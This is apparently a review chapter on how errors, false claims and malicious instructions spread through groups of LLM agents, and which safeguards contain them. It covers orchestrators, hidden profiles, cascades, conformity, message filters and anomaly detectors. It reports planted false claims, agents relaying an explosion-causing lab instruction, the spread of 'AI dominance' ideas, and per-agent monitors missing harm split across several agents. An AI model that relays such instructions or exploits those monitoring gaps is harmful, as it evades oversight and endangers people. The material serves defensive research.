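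Huang and colleagues suggest another reason for the hierarchical systems' apparent advantage. The agent at the top saw several answers to the same question, so it could compare a faulty answer with a sound one. An orchestrator that gives each worker a different section cannot make that comparison. The hierarchical systems may also have looked better because one linear system and one flat system did only the programming task, where errors did the most damage.

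Huang and colleagues then added two checks to the weaker structures. They told every agent to challenge what it received, and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the two most vulnerable systems, one linear and one flat, the checks together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. Neither system had a hierarchy, so much of the protection people attribute to a hub may be available without one.

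Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, isolates the supervisor's check, though with calculated votes rather than live agents. Nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question, and the supervisor takes the majority answer. If each worker is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 1.96% of the time. If the workers all rely on the same bad evidence in 10% of cases, and each is wrong 80% of the time in those cases, the supervisor's error rate rises to 11.57%.

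Krishnamaneni then adds a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time but can check only about a quarter of the cases. Checking the close votes reduces the error rate to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for checking cases at random. But if the bad evidence misleads each worker 90% of the time, random checks give a lower error rate (9.41%) than checks on close votes (9.98%). Badly misled workers tend to agree, so their mistakes don't produce close votes. In that case 24% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, and checking unanimous votes first reduces the error rate to 6.73%.

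All of this depends on the verifier having better evidence than the workers. If bad evidence misleads the workers 80% of the time and always misleads the verifier, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% without checks. An orchestrator that reads the same sources as its workers and runs on the same model could easily be in this position.

Some evidence also comes from live agents. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a defence that left the network's links unchanged cut amplification from 1.45 to 1.12 in the hub-heavy network. In a study by Xie and colleagues, a message-screening layer cut the share of agents reached by a false claim in one LangGraph group from 80% to between 4% and 18%. Both studies compare the same network with and without the defence, so they are better evidence about checking than a comparison of a hub with a ring.

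### When the orchestrator is wrong

Huang and colleagues did not test a faulty orchestrator. In their hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was a debater or a solver, and the judge or critic that gave the final answer was always sound. The 5.5-point drop therefore measures the effect of a faulty worker under a sound orchestrator. The closest test of a faulty orchestrator is Xie and colleagues' experiment, where the false claim reached 100% of the group.

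An orchestrator can also go wrong without anyone planting anything. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced the causes of failures in research, programming, using websites and answering questions from retrieved documents. It concludes that the orchestrator is the bottleneck because it loses track of the overall logic of a long job, and that the workers' tools were usually not the problem.

This suggests giving the orchestrator the best model available, but Kim and colleagues' results don't support that as a general rule. On web research, they paired strong orchestrators with weak workers and then swapped the roles:

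| Developer | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% |
| Google | 18% | 23% |

Strong workers helped slightly more than a strong orchestrator in every comparison. The gap in any one row is small enough to be chance, and web research may depend unusually heavily on the agents that do the searching. With OpenAI's and Google's models, groups with weak models in one role, whether orchestrator or worker, did 13 to 19 points worse than groups with strong models in both.

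Even a careful orchestrator can lose correct information when it summarises. Krishnamaneni gives an example with nine workers in three teams, each with a lead that reports to a supervisor. Suppose two workers vote yes in each of the first two teams and nobody does in the third. Two leads report yes and one reports no, so the supervisor announces yes, although five of the nine workers voted no. With independent errors, this arrangement raises the error rate to 3.02%, from 1.96% when all nine votes are counted directly. If each lead passes up its number of yes votes instead of a verdict, the error rate returns to 1.96%, which requires one extra bit per lead. Real workers send prose, which is harder to count, but the same reasoning supports passing up the evidence along with the conclusion.

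A group can also do without an orchestrator. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents publish findings to a common store and build on one another's messages without waiting for each other. When one agent failed at every step, it published nothing, and the group lost only what that agent would have contributed. An orchestrator that failed at every step would halt the whole group. But an agent that publishes nothing is about the easiest fault to survive, and one that confidently published false findings would be a much harder test for a common store.

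For groups that keep an orchestrator, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends simple trials before deployment. An engineer can delay one worker or corrupt its input, then check whether the orchestrator can tell missing evidence from late or conflicting evidence. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) presents a model that uses measurements of how each agent responds to errors to predict how strongly those errors will spread through a system. With this model, an engineer could measure the orchestrator separately, whereas Xie and colleagues fitted a single $\beta$ to every link in a group.

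Checking the orchestrator's plan before it reaches the workers seems worth the effort. In the earlier example, five workers each err 5% of the time, and the orchestrator catches three in four of their errors but spoils 5% of reports itself. The report fails 10.8% of the time. If the orchestrator missed one worker error in eight instead of one in four, the failure rate would fall to 7.9%. A separate check that catches three in four of the orchestrator's own errors would instead reduce it to 7.3%, and the checker would have to read only one plan rather than five drafts.

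## When shared information improves a group's judgement and when it spoils it

In Krishnamaneni's study, the supervisor made fewer mistakes when each team lead passed up its number of yes votes instead of a verdict. Groups of people lose information in similar ways, and psychologists and economists studied the problem long before LLM agents existed. People may fail to mention the facts that matter, or they may see what others chose but not why, and copy the choice.

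### Facts that only one member knows

A group faces a hidden profile when the facts everyone holds favour the wrong option and facts held by single members reveal the right one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to pick the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every student read all of these points, 83% of the groups chose A.

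In the other groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good ones, with a different two for each student. Together the four students still had every fact, but only 18% of these groups chose A. Discussion didn't help, even though Stasser and Titus had told the students that others in the group might know things they didn't. In one version, where each student also read all of B's good points but only one of its bad ones, support for B rose from 61% of students before the discussion to 75% after it.

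Stasser and Titus attribute this to which facts people tend to mention. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time, but a fact that all four know comes up about 76% ($1 - 0.7^4$). Members also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

Later experiments support this account. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that decision quality in three-person groups depended only on how much unshared information came up. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of physicians diagnosing hypothetical cases showed the same bias, mentioning shared facts earlier and more often than unshared ones.

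### Hidden profiles among LLM agents

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for LLM agents. In one, four agents must choose North Hill, East Town or West City as a refuge. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels stocked with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire blocks the truck. The agents must combine the first two facts to rule out the bridge and the last two to rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, still reachable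 by a driveway, as the right answer.

Across 15 models, groups got 30.1% of the tasks right, while single agents with all the facts got 80.7%. The best groups, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Larger models and models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

Li and colleagues tried several simple remedies with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks. Accuracy was 11% after five rounds of discussion, 23% after fifteen and 13% after twenty. Telling agents that others might have different information raised accuracy to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Without such instructions, human groups got 38.5% on the same tasks, compared with GPT-4.1's 23%, although people did worse than GPT-4.1 when each had all the facts (60% against 73%).

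Adding agents also seemed to hurt performance. Groups of three scored 51%, groups of four 32% and groups of seven 2%. The exact figures mean little, because each group size had different tasks and groups of seven had only five. But operators often add agents to bring in more information, and here the agents mostly didn't share the extra information they had.

Anthropic's August 2026 study used an easier format, in which four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups running Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups running the other models. Those lower rates are worse than a coin toss, although tied votes also counted as failures. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

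This is some of the best evidence that better models would solve the problem. Li and colleagues saw no reliable benefit from stronger models, but they tested models from 2025, which may all have been too weak. Even so, Anthropic's results seem to show one model doing something the others mostly can't, rather than steady improvement from model to model.

### Sharing facts, summaries or conclusions

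Li and colleagues changed what agents shared in 18 tasks to test whether groups fail because agents don't mention their facts or because they can't combine them.

| How the group worked | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Another agent summarises the discussion each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts for two rounds, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
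| Every agent posts all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them. The summaries helped GPT-4.1 much less than full disclosure did, probably because a summary contains only what an agent has already mentioned.

Posting everything is practical when each agent holds a dozen short facts, but less so when each has read a hundred documents. The third row describes a more realistic compromise. In each exchange round, every agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

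The gains in the table may be too large. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 55% on the whole benchmark but only 17.3% on these 18 tasks, even though Li and colleagues picked 15 of them at random. The ordinary discussions in this test may have gone unusually badly. Still, a score of 73% to 80% is good by the benchmark's standards, and GPT-4.1 reached it through a change in the order of the conversation, which supports the view that good design keeps failures contained.

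### Copying choices without seeing the evidence

Sharing conclusions can also do harm when no one is withholding anything. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens among perfectly rational people. In an information cascade, an agent does best to ignore its own information because the choices it has seen others make are stronger evidence. Unlike the cascades of errors in earlier sections, information cascades don't require anyone to reason badly, and they can settle on the right answer.

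Suppose several agents say in turn whether heat-pump sales rose or fell last year, and the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand. Each agent has a private source that is right two times in three, and the sources err independently. An agent can see the earlier answers but not the sources behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent follows its own source.

The first agent repeats what its source says, so the second agent can infer that source from the answer. If the second agent's own source agrees, it gives the same answer. If the two sources disagree, the evidence is balanced and it follows its own. The first two answers therefore always reveal what the first two sources say. Suppose both agents answered "rose". The third agent then answers "rose" even if its own source says "fell", because it has two sources against one. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from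 the third's answer, so it also answers "rose" whatever its own source says, as does every agent after it.

The first two sources are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the third agent starts again as if it were the first. The chance that the group ends up locked into the wrong answer is therefore

$$\frac{1/9}{4/9 + 1/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

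If the agents pooled their sources and took the majority, they would do much better, provided there were enough of them. The table compares the last agent's error rate with that of a pooled decision.

| Agents | Last agent wrong, seeing only answers | Group wrong, pooling all sources |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 21 | 20.0% | 5.6% |
| 101 | 20.0% | 0.03% |

Which they do hardly matters with five agents, because five weak sources provide little evidence however the group combines them. But with 101 agents, nearly all the evidence goes unused.

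The tie rule affects how often the group goes wrong. In the original model, an agent with balanced evidence tosses a coin, and the group locks onto the wrong answer two times in seven (29%), compared with one in five when such an agent follows its own source. The coin toss sometimes makes the second agent repeat the first one's answer against its own source, and later agents can't tell when this has happened. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of later research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes an overconfident agent that has the same effect as the better tie rule, because trusting its own source a little too much gives later agents more information.

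A slightly better-informed agent can harm a group's judgement by going first. If the first agent's source is right 68% of the time, the others' sources are right 67% of the time, and everybody knows this, every later agent copies the first even when its own source disagrees. The group is then wrong 32% of the time. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem. The equivalent for a group of LLM agents would be for the orchestrator or the strongest model to give its opinion last.

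Information cascades are also easy to break. A hundred identical answers may rest on only two sources. If someone publishes one more source that supports the opposite answer, the next agent whose own source also disagrees has two sources on each side, and follows its own. An operator who suspects that a group has settled too early might do more good by adding one piece of evidence than by asking everyone to think again.

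### Do LLM agents herd?

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices better than the rational updating assumed in the theory. People who follow this rule reason in a less sophisticated way, but their choices give others more information to use.

LLM agents seem to copy one another more than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, each agent picked four of 48 AI-generated songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without information about the others. Another 16 groups of 720 agents could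 see how many recommendations each song had received, and in half of those groups the most recommended songs were also at the top of the list.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the counts moved each group away from independent judgement, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is song $i$'s share of recommendations in a group that saw the counts, and $q_i$ is its share among the independent agents. $D$ is zero if the shares are identical. On average, $D$ was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts, and four times when the list was also sorted by popularity.

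In 15 of 16 human groups, choices also matched independent tastes more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The LLM groups showed no consistent improvement, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. Reasoning models and models with higher scores on general benchmarks herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when lists were ranked.

The comparison with people is rough, because people heard songs and downloaded them while the agents read lyrics. There is also no right answer about which song to recommend, and some agents might have kept to their own judgement longer if they had been judging evidence. The comparison between agents that saw the counts and agents that didn't is much cleaner, and all 13 models moved away from their independent judgement.

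Testers may be able to predict this kind of copying by testing a single agent. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. Measurements of a single agent were enough to predict how far posts spread through a network, including how many initial sharers it took to set off a large cascade. The predictions failed if they ignored how many of those accounts had shared the post.

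### Why one level of trust cannot work

If agents copy each other too readily, an obvious remedy is to make them more sceptical, and another of Anthropic's experiments tested scepticism. One agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

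Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the better policy. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% correct decisions, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

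This looks like the reverse of the hidden-profile problem, in which one agent has a fact that nobody else can confirm and the group needs to believe it. Here, one agent reports something that others contradict, and the listener needs to reject it. Anthropic argues that raising or lowering overall trust will fix one problem and make the other worse.

For example, suppose an agent receives 100 surprising reports, each from a single source, and half of them are true. If it accepts 80% of them regardless of content, it believes 40 false reports and rejects 10 true ones. If it accepts only 20%, it believes 10 false reports and rejects 40 true ones. Either way, it makes 50 mistakes. An agent that could accept 80% of the true reports and only 20% of the false ones would make 20. When most surprising reports are true, accepting more of them reduces mistakes, and when most are false, accepting fewer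 does, but an agent in a new group usually doesn't know which is the case.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found much the same trade-off in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after learning that four other models had all given a different answer. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when the others are all wrong. Receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when the others are all right.

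When a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, models abandoned 23% of their right answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 71% on SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts. Hussain and Nielbo then tried six methods of making models less conformist. The five that asked for an immediate answer raised Resistance only by lowering Receptivity. On all three sets of questions, plotting Resistance against Receptivity for these five methods and the untreated models gave points close to a straight line.

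Reflection, the strongest published method, raised Resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered Receptivity by 15.3 points. It therefore improves accuracy overall only if agents with right answers meet wrong groups about twice as often as agents with wrong answers meet right groups. In a group that is usually right, it would lower accuracy.

The sixth method asked the model to reason through the question before answering. In MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer, this raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6. On hard science questions and on SimpleQA, it had the same trade-off as the other methods. Reasoning helps when it gives an agent its own evidence to compare with what other agents say, which it can't do when the question is, for example, the date of an obscure event.

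Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) report in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that wrong groups are more influential than right ones. Four small open models changed right answers to wrong ones 15.6% of the time when six simulated peers disagreed with one another, and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. The rate of changes from wrong to right rose less, from 32.7% to 51.5%, when all six peers were right.

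The title slightly overstates this evidence. In the groups that disagreed, three of the six peers already gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so making all six right was a smaller change than making all six give the same wrong answer. One of the four models, Mistral-7B, also showed the opposite pattern. Unanimous wrong peers raised its harmful changes by about 10 points, while unanimous right peers raised its useful changes by about 15. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions a model gets wrong on its own are probably harder. Their results do agree with Hussain and Nielbo's on one point, which is that asking models to reflect and then revise made them less willing to change their answers, whether or not they should have.

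### A forum for finding software flaws

Trust matters less when other agents can check a claim themselves. Agents can usually check another agent's claim to have found a flaw in a program, and here sharing information seems to have done more good than harm. The 45 agents in Anthropic's flaw search reviewed one another's findings on their forum, and a separate agent then decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents independently, each on its own section of code.

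With Mythos Preview, the group with the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 9.9 flaws per million tokens with the forum and 3.2 without it, so the group with the forum looks about three times as productive.

Most of that advantage probably came from something other than the forum, perhaps the group's freedom to choose where to search. The independent agents had to search each project's core code, while the group could look anywhere and found roughly half of its flaws outside the core. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in cost per flaw when only flaws in the core code are counted. A fairer test would let the independent agents search anywhere too.

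The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic calls them largely complementary. That is true of what the group added, since the independent agents missed nearly all the flaws it found. But the independent agents added only nine flaws to the group's findings, which already included 12 of their 21.

The forum may still have helped in ways that the totals don't isolate. Agents built themselves tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which is hard to do without knowing what the others are working on. The task was also forgiving, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work, and a false finding had to get past other agents and the final judge. Agents building one program together have neither advantage, and Anthropic's game-building swarms did badly with a similar forum.

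### Independent answers, dissent and sources

Having agents answer before they see what others think can prevent an information cascade. In the song experiment, two random halves of the independent agents made almost identical recommendations overall, while groups that saw the counts often ended up with different favourites. But independent answers don't help with a hidden profile. Before any discussion, agents on HiddenBench were right only 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model, because the facts they all had pointed to the wrong option. If they voted at that stage, nearly all of them would make the same mistake. It makes more sense for agents to exchange facts first and keep their conclusions to themselves until they vote.

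Another common proposal is to make sure that at least one agent disagrees. Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to take an adversarial stance. On three tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. An agent told to disagree will argue against right answers as well as wrong ones, and Gemini's answers were mostly right to begin with.

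Dissent that comes from evidence is more reliable. When one of the peers in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment gave the right answer against a wrong majority, models abandoned right answers 15% of the time on MMLU, down from 23% when the peers were unanimous. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the drop to what the dissenter said, not to the broken unanimity. They also found that a peer who claimed to be certain was less persuasive than one who only gave an answer, while a one-line reason made even a wrong answer slightly more persuasive. Requiring agents to give reasons therefore gives little protection unless something checks the reasons.

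A group can also ask for input from agents that haven't said much. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that decides which agent speaks next and what to ask it, but never answers the group's question itself. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. If the group has become confident without hearing much new evidence, the controller asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading option. If the discussion has become repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned.

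Across 12 models on HiddenBench, a controller with simple fixed rules averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 26% when agents took turns. Agents that had all the facts and voted without talking averaged about 70%. Of the controller's four kinds of request, removing the one that asked the quietest agent to share its facts lowered accuracy the most. Challenging the favourite made only a modest difference. This fits Stasser and Titus's explanation that the main problem is that some facts never come up.

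However, the controller uses many more model calls than taking turns does, because it tests how each possible request would change the agents' beliefs before committing to one. Every score for the controllers is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests that Babu and colleagues scored them on 45 of the 65 tasks, while the figures for taking turns fit the full set. The difference in tasks could account for a few points of the gap, but surely not for 57.

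On a second benchmark, about planning group trips, agents that received all the facts and voted without discussion were right 37% of the time. Agents that started with separate facts and took turns speaking reached 50%, and the best controller reached 67%. So giving every agent all the facts is not always best. A model can fail to use an important fact in a long list, and it may be more likely to use that fact when another agent presents it as a reason to change the decision.

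Recording where each claim came from has been tested less. The policy of ignoring a scout after two contradictions works only if the listener knows which scout sent each report. Labelling agents by rank is a poor substitute. When the peers disagreed and Qu and colleagues labelled one of them as something like a team leader, harmful changes rose from 15.6% to 20.6% and useful ones fell from 32.7% to 30.4%.

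In the heat-pump example, requiring each agent to post its source along with its answer would prevent the information cascade. Later agents could count the sources instead of the answers. They could also see when two sources got their information from the same place, such as two articles that both quote an undated trade blog.

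## Whether safeguards on each agent protect the whole group

Posting sources helps agents judge what other agents tell them, but operators usually want some protection that works even when an agent judges badly. They can add it to each agent, to the messages between agents, or to the orchestrator.

### What a check on one agent can miss

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees runs an anonymous staff survey, and someone asks three agents with access to the results who wrote one harsh comment. The first agent gives the author's department, which employs one in 20 of the staff. The second gives an age band that covers one in five, and the third gives the year the author joined, which one in ten share. Each answer alone leaves at least 50 possible authors. If the three traits are independent, the answers together leave about one ($1{,}000 / (20 \times 5 \times 10)$). A filter that checks only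 one agent's answers would miss this, because no single answer identifies the author.

Anderson describes a 2025 case in which Anthropic's monitoring missed a hacking campaign because the harm was visible only when several agents' tasks were viewed together. To Anderson's knowledge, all current monitoring protocols still monitor each agent separately.

In the survey example, the company could install a monitor that reads all three agents' answers. That would be harder if the agents belonged to different organisations, such as an employer, a pension provider and a recruiter. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures between organisations cannot be addressed by any one organisation's controls.

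This weakness applies to harms built from harmless parts. When a harm spreads by persuasion, each agent receives the whole bad idea and has a chance to refuse it, so a safeguard on each agent could work well.

### Teaching each agent to refuse

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different jobs. After the agents had started a normal project, one of them received a malicious instruction that would cause an explosion if the laboratory robot carried it out. Agents often passed the instruction on in their own words.

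Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence, applied to every agent. Safety instructions told the agents to beware of suspicious messages. "Vaccines" were false memories of having received a different malicious instruction and handled it safely. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses malicious instructions, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop them from spreading. They separately measured cooperation by how often agents carried out odd but harmless requests.

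| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Over 180 runs with each defence, explosions fell from 42 with no defence to 22 or 23 with instructions and 18 with active vaccines. The difference in explosions between instructions and active vaccines could easily be chance, but the difference in cooperation is much too large for that. One version of GPT-4o accepted 92% of the harmless requests without a defence and only 17% with active instructions. Instructions also didn't make every model safer. With GPT-3.5, active instructions raised explosions from 5 in 36 runs to 12.

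So the "tax" in the title is a drop in compliance with odd requests, which the safety instructions caused and the vaccines did not measurably cause. This drop may not matter much to a laboratory that rarely gets such requests. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not track how well agents collaborate. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) nevertheless describes the tax as a loss of collaboration efficiency and task performance, neither of which Peigné and colleagues measured directly.

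An agent-level defence can protect a group even when it fails for one agent. In one run with active vaccines, the first agent obeyed the malicious instruction and passed it on, but the agents that received it refused and warned the others.

Newer models may also be less susceptible. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared programming project and prompted one of them to promote and spread an idea. The ideas included whale conservation, the global dominance of one country, and the dominance of AI systems over people. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. In one group, agents that were supposed to be programming set up a "cetacean acoustic preservation project".

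Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could message only one other agent, ideas seldom reached the rest. A brief warning in the prompt made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now.

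A warning can protect a group from this kind of spread even if it sometimes fails. Suppose each convinced agent writes to five agents that have not heard the idea, and each of them accepts it with probability $q$. A convinced agent then convinces $5q$ others on average. If $q$ is 0.3, that is 1.5 agents, so the idea tends to spread. If a warning cuts $q$ to 0.1, the average falls to 0.5, and the idea dies out after reaching two agents on average, including the first ($1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$). Limiting the spread is not enough in the chemistry laboratory, where it took only one agent with control of the robot to cause the explosion.

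The generic instructions in the laboratory were much less effective than the warning given to the programming agents. The warning may have worked better because it was specifically about self-propagating ideas, but the models and tasks also differed. The warned agents were almost totally immune, but this doesn't show whether they also became suspicious of good ideas. Anderson also cautions that it may be hard to simulate the ideas that would actually arise and spread among agents.

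### Filtering claims

A message filter works outside the agents, so it doesn't depend on their willingness to refuse. The screening layer that Xie and colleagues tested on LangGraph, mentioned earlier, leaves the links between agents unchanged and inspects each message before delivery:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A second, smaller model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. The filter passes claims that follow from the record and blocks claims that contradict it.
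3. Claims that do neither are uncertain. Depending on the setting, the filter either looks for evidence about them or forwards them with a label.
4. If the filter blocks a claim, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a limited number of attempts, it removes the claim.

Under the Speed setting, the system never looks for evidence on uncertain claims. Under Balanced, it does so only for claims from influential agents, such as an orchestrator, and under Strict, it does so for every uncertain claim.

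Xie and colleagues planted false claims, some plain and some persuasive, in groups of agents built with three frameworks. They compared their filter with three other safeguards: self-checking, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it; AGrail, which judges whole messages; and a control-flow guard, which judges whether one agent may hand work to another.

| Safeguard | Output free of the false claim | Output also usable | Tokens in a usable run | Tokens per usable output, counting failures |
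|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 40,000 |
| Filter, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 24,000 |
| Filter, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 34,000 |
| Filter, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 62,000 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 181,000 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 83,000 |

The last column shows the tokens used in a usable run divided by the share of runs that were usable. It assumes that failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones. On that basis, the Speed setting needs fewer tokens than self-checking to produce a usable run when false claims are present, although each of its runs uses more. Speed also takes about 150 seconds for a usable run, compared with 92 for self-checking.

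The results for AGrail and the control-flow guard show that measuring safety alone can be misleading, because a safeguard can keep a false claim out of a report by preventing the report from being written. On AutoGen, a framework in which every agent can talk to every other, AGrail kept plain false claims out of every final output, but only 8% of the runs produced anything usable. Rejecting a whole message because of one bad sentence also removes the good sentences that the next agent needs. Xie and colleagues adapted both safeguards themselves, so the comparison may favor their own filter.

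They also report that their filter prevents infection in at least 89% of runs, but this figure is the Speed setting's average over nine combinations of framework and type of claim. In the worst combination, which used LangGraph, Speed kept only 58% of outputs clean. The Strict setting kept 85% clean there, but only 77% against another kind of persuasive claim, the same as Speed.

The filter barely helped unless it could block or return claims. When Xie and colleagues turned off that ability, only 3% of outputs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no filter at all, and the run still used nearly five times as many tokens as an unprotected one. An operator who adds a monitor that can't stop anything could likewise use many more tokens for almost no added protection.

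Every run in the comparison contained a planted false claim, so the table doesn't show how the filter affects a group that is working normally. The filter would probably cause problems with true claims that only one agent can support, such as the warning about the dam in the hidden-profile task. The other agents' knowledge neither implies nor contradicts that warning, so the filter would mark it uncertain. The Speed setting would forward it with a label, and Strict would confirm it only if its knowledge base covered the dam. Groups already give too little weight to such facts, and a label might make this worse. A false claim in the confirmed record would do more damage, because the filter would then block attempts to correct it.

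### Removing suspicious agents

Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, try to identify faulty agents from the pattern of a conversation, without a record of confirmed facts. Their detector represents the conversation as a graph, in which each point is one agent's response in one round and each line is a message. A neural network compresses the graph and then tries to rebuild it. Responses and links that it rebuilds badly are suspicious. The error it tries to minimise is

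$$L = \alpha L_{\text{responses}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{links}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the responses get relative to the links. Training also includes a term that rewards compression. Nobody has to tell the network which agents are faulty. GUARDIAN removes at most one agent per round, the most suspicious one, and the others carry on.

The main tests used four agents answering the same questions. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o when one agent had been corrupted.

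| Questions | Ordinary debate | DyLAN | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.2% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 45.2% | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 22.2% | 37.3% | 39.4% |

GUARDIAN did much better than ordinary debate, but DyLAN, a framework that Zhou and colleagues class as having no defence, achieved about nine-tenths of the same gains. The two differ by only one or two percentage points on samples of 100 questions. Zhou and colleagues also tried the two checks that Huang, Zhou and colleagues had used to recover most of the performance lost to a faulty agent. On the general-knowledge questions, these checks reduced accuracy to 45% when agents challenged one another and 39% with an inspector.

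On average, GUARDIAN detected more than 80% of the anomalies. Depending on the test, 8% to 31% of the agents it removed were sound. These mistakes seem tolerable when one agent in four is faulty, but they would make up a much larger share of removals if fewer agents were faulty. For example, if a detector catches 80% of faulty agents and 20% of its removals are mistakes, then in a group of 100 agents, 25 of them faulty, it removes 20 faulty agents and 5 of the 75 sound ones. If it removed the same proportions of faulty and sound agents from a group of 1,000 with only 10 faulty, it would remove 8 faulty agents and 66 sound ones, so 89% of its removals would be mistakes.

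Wrongly removing an agent did little harm in these tests because all the agents had the same question and none had a special role. In the heat-pump report, removing the agent that covers regulation would leave a gap no other agent could fill. A detector that looks for unusual responses might also flag the only agent that knows an important fact, or the only one that avoided an error the others made.

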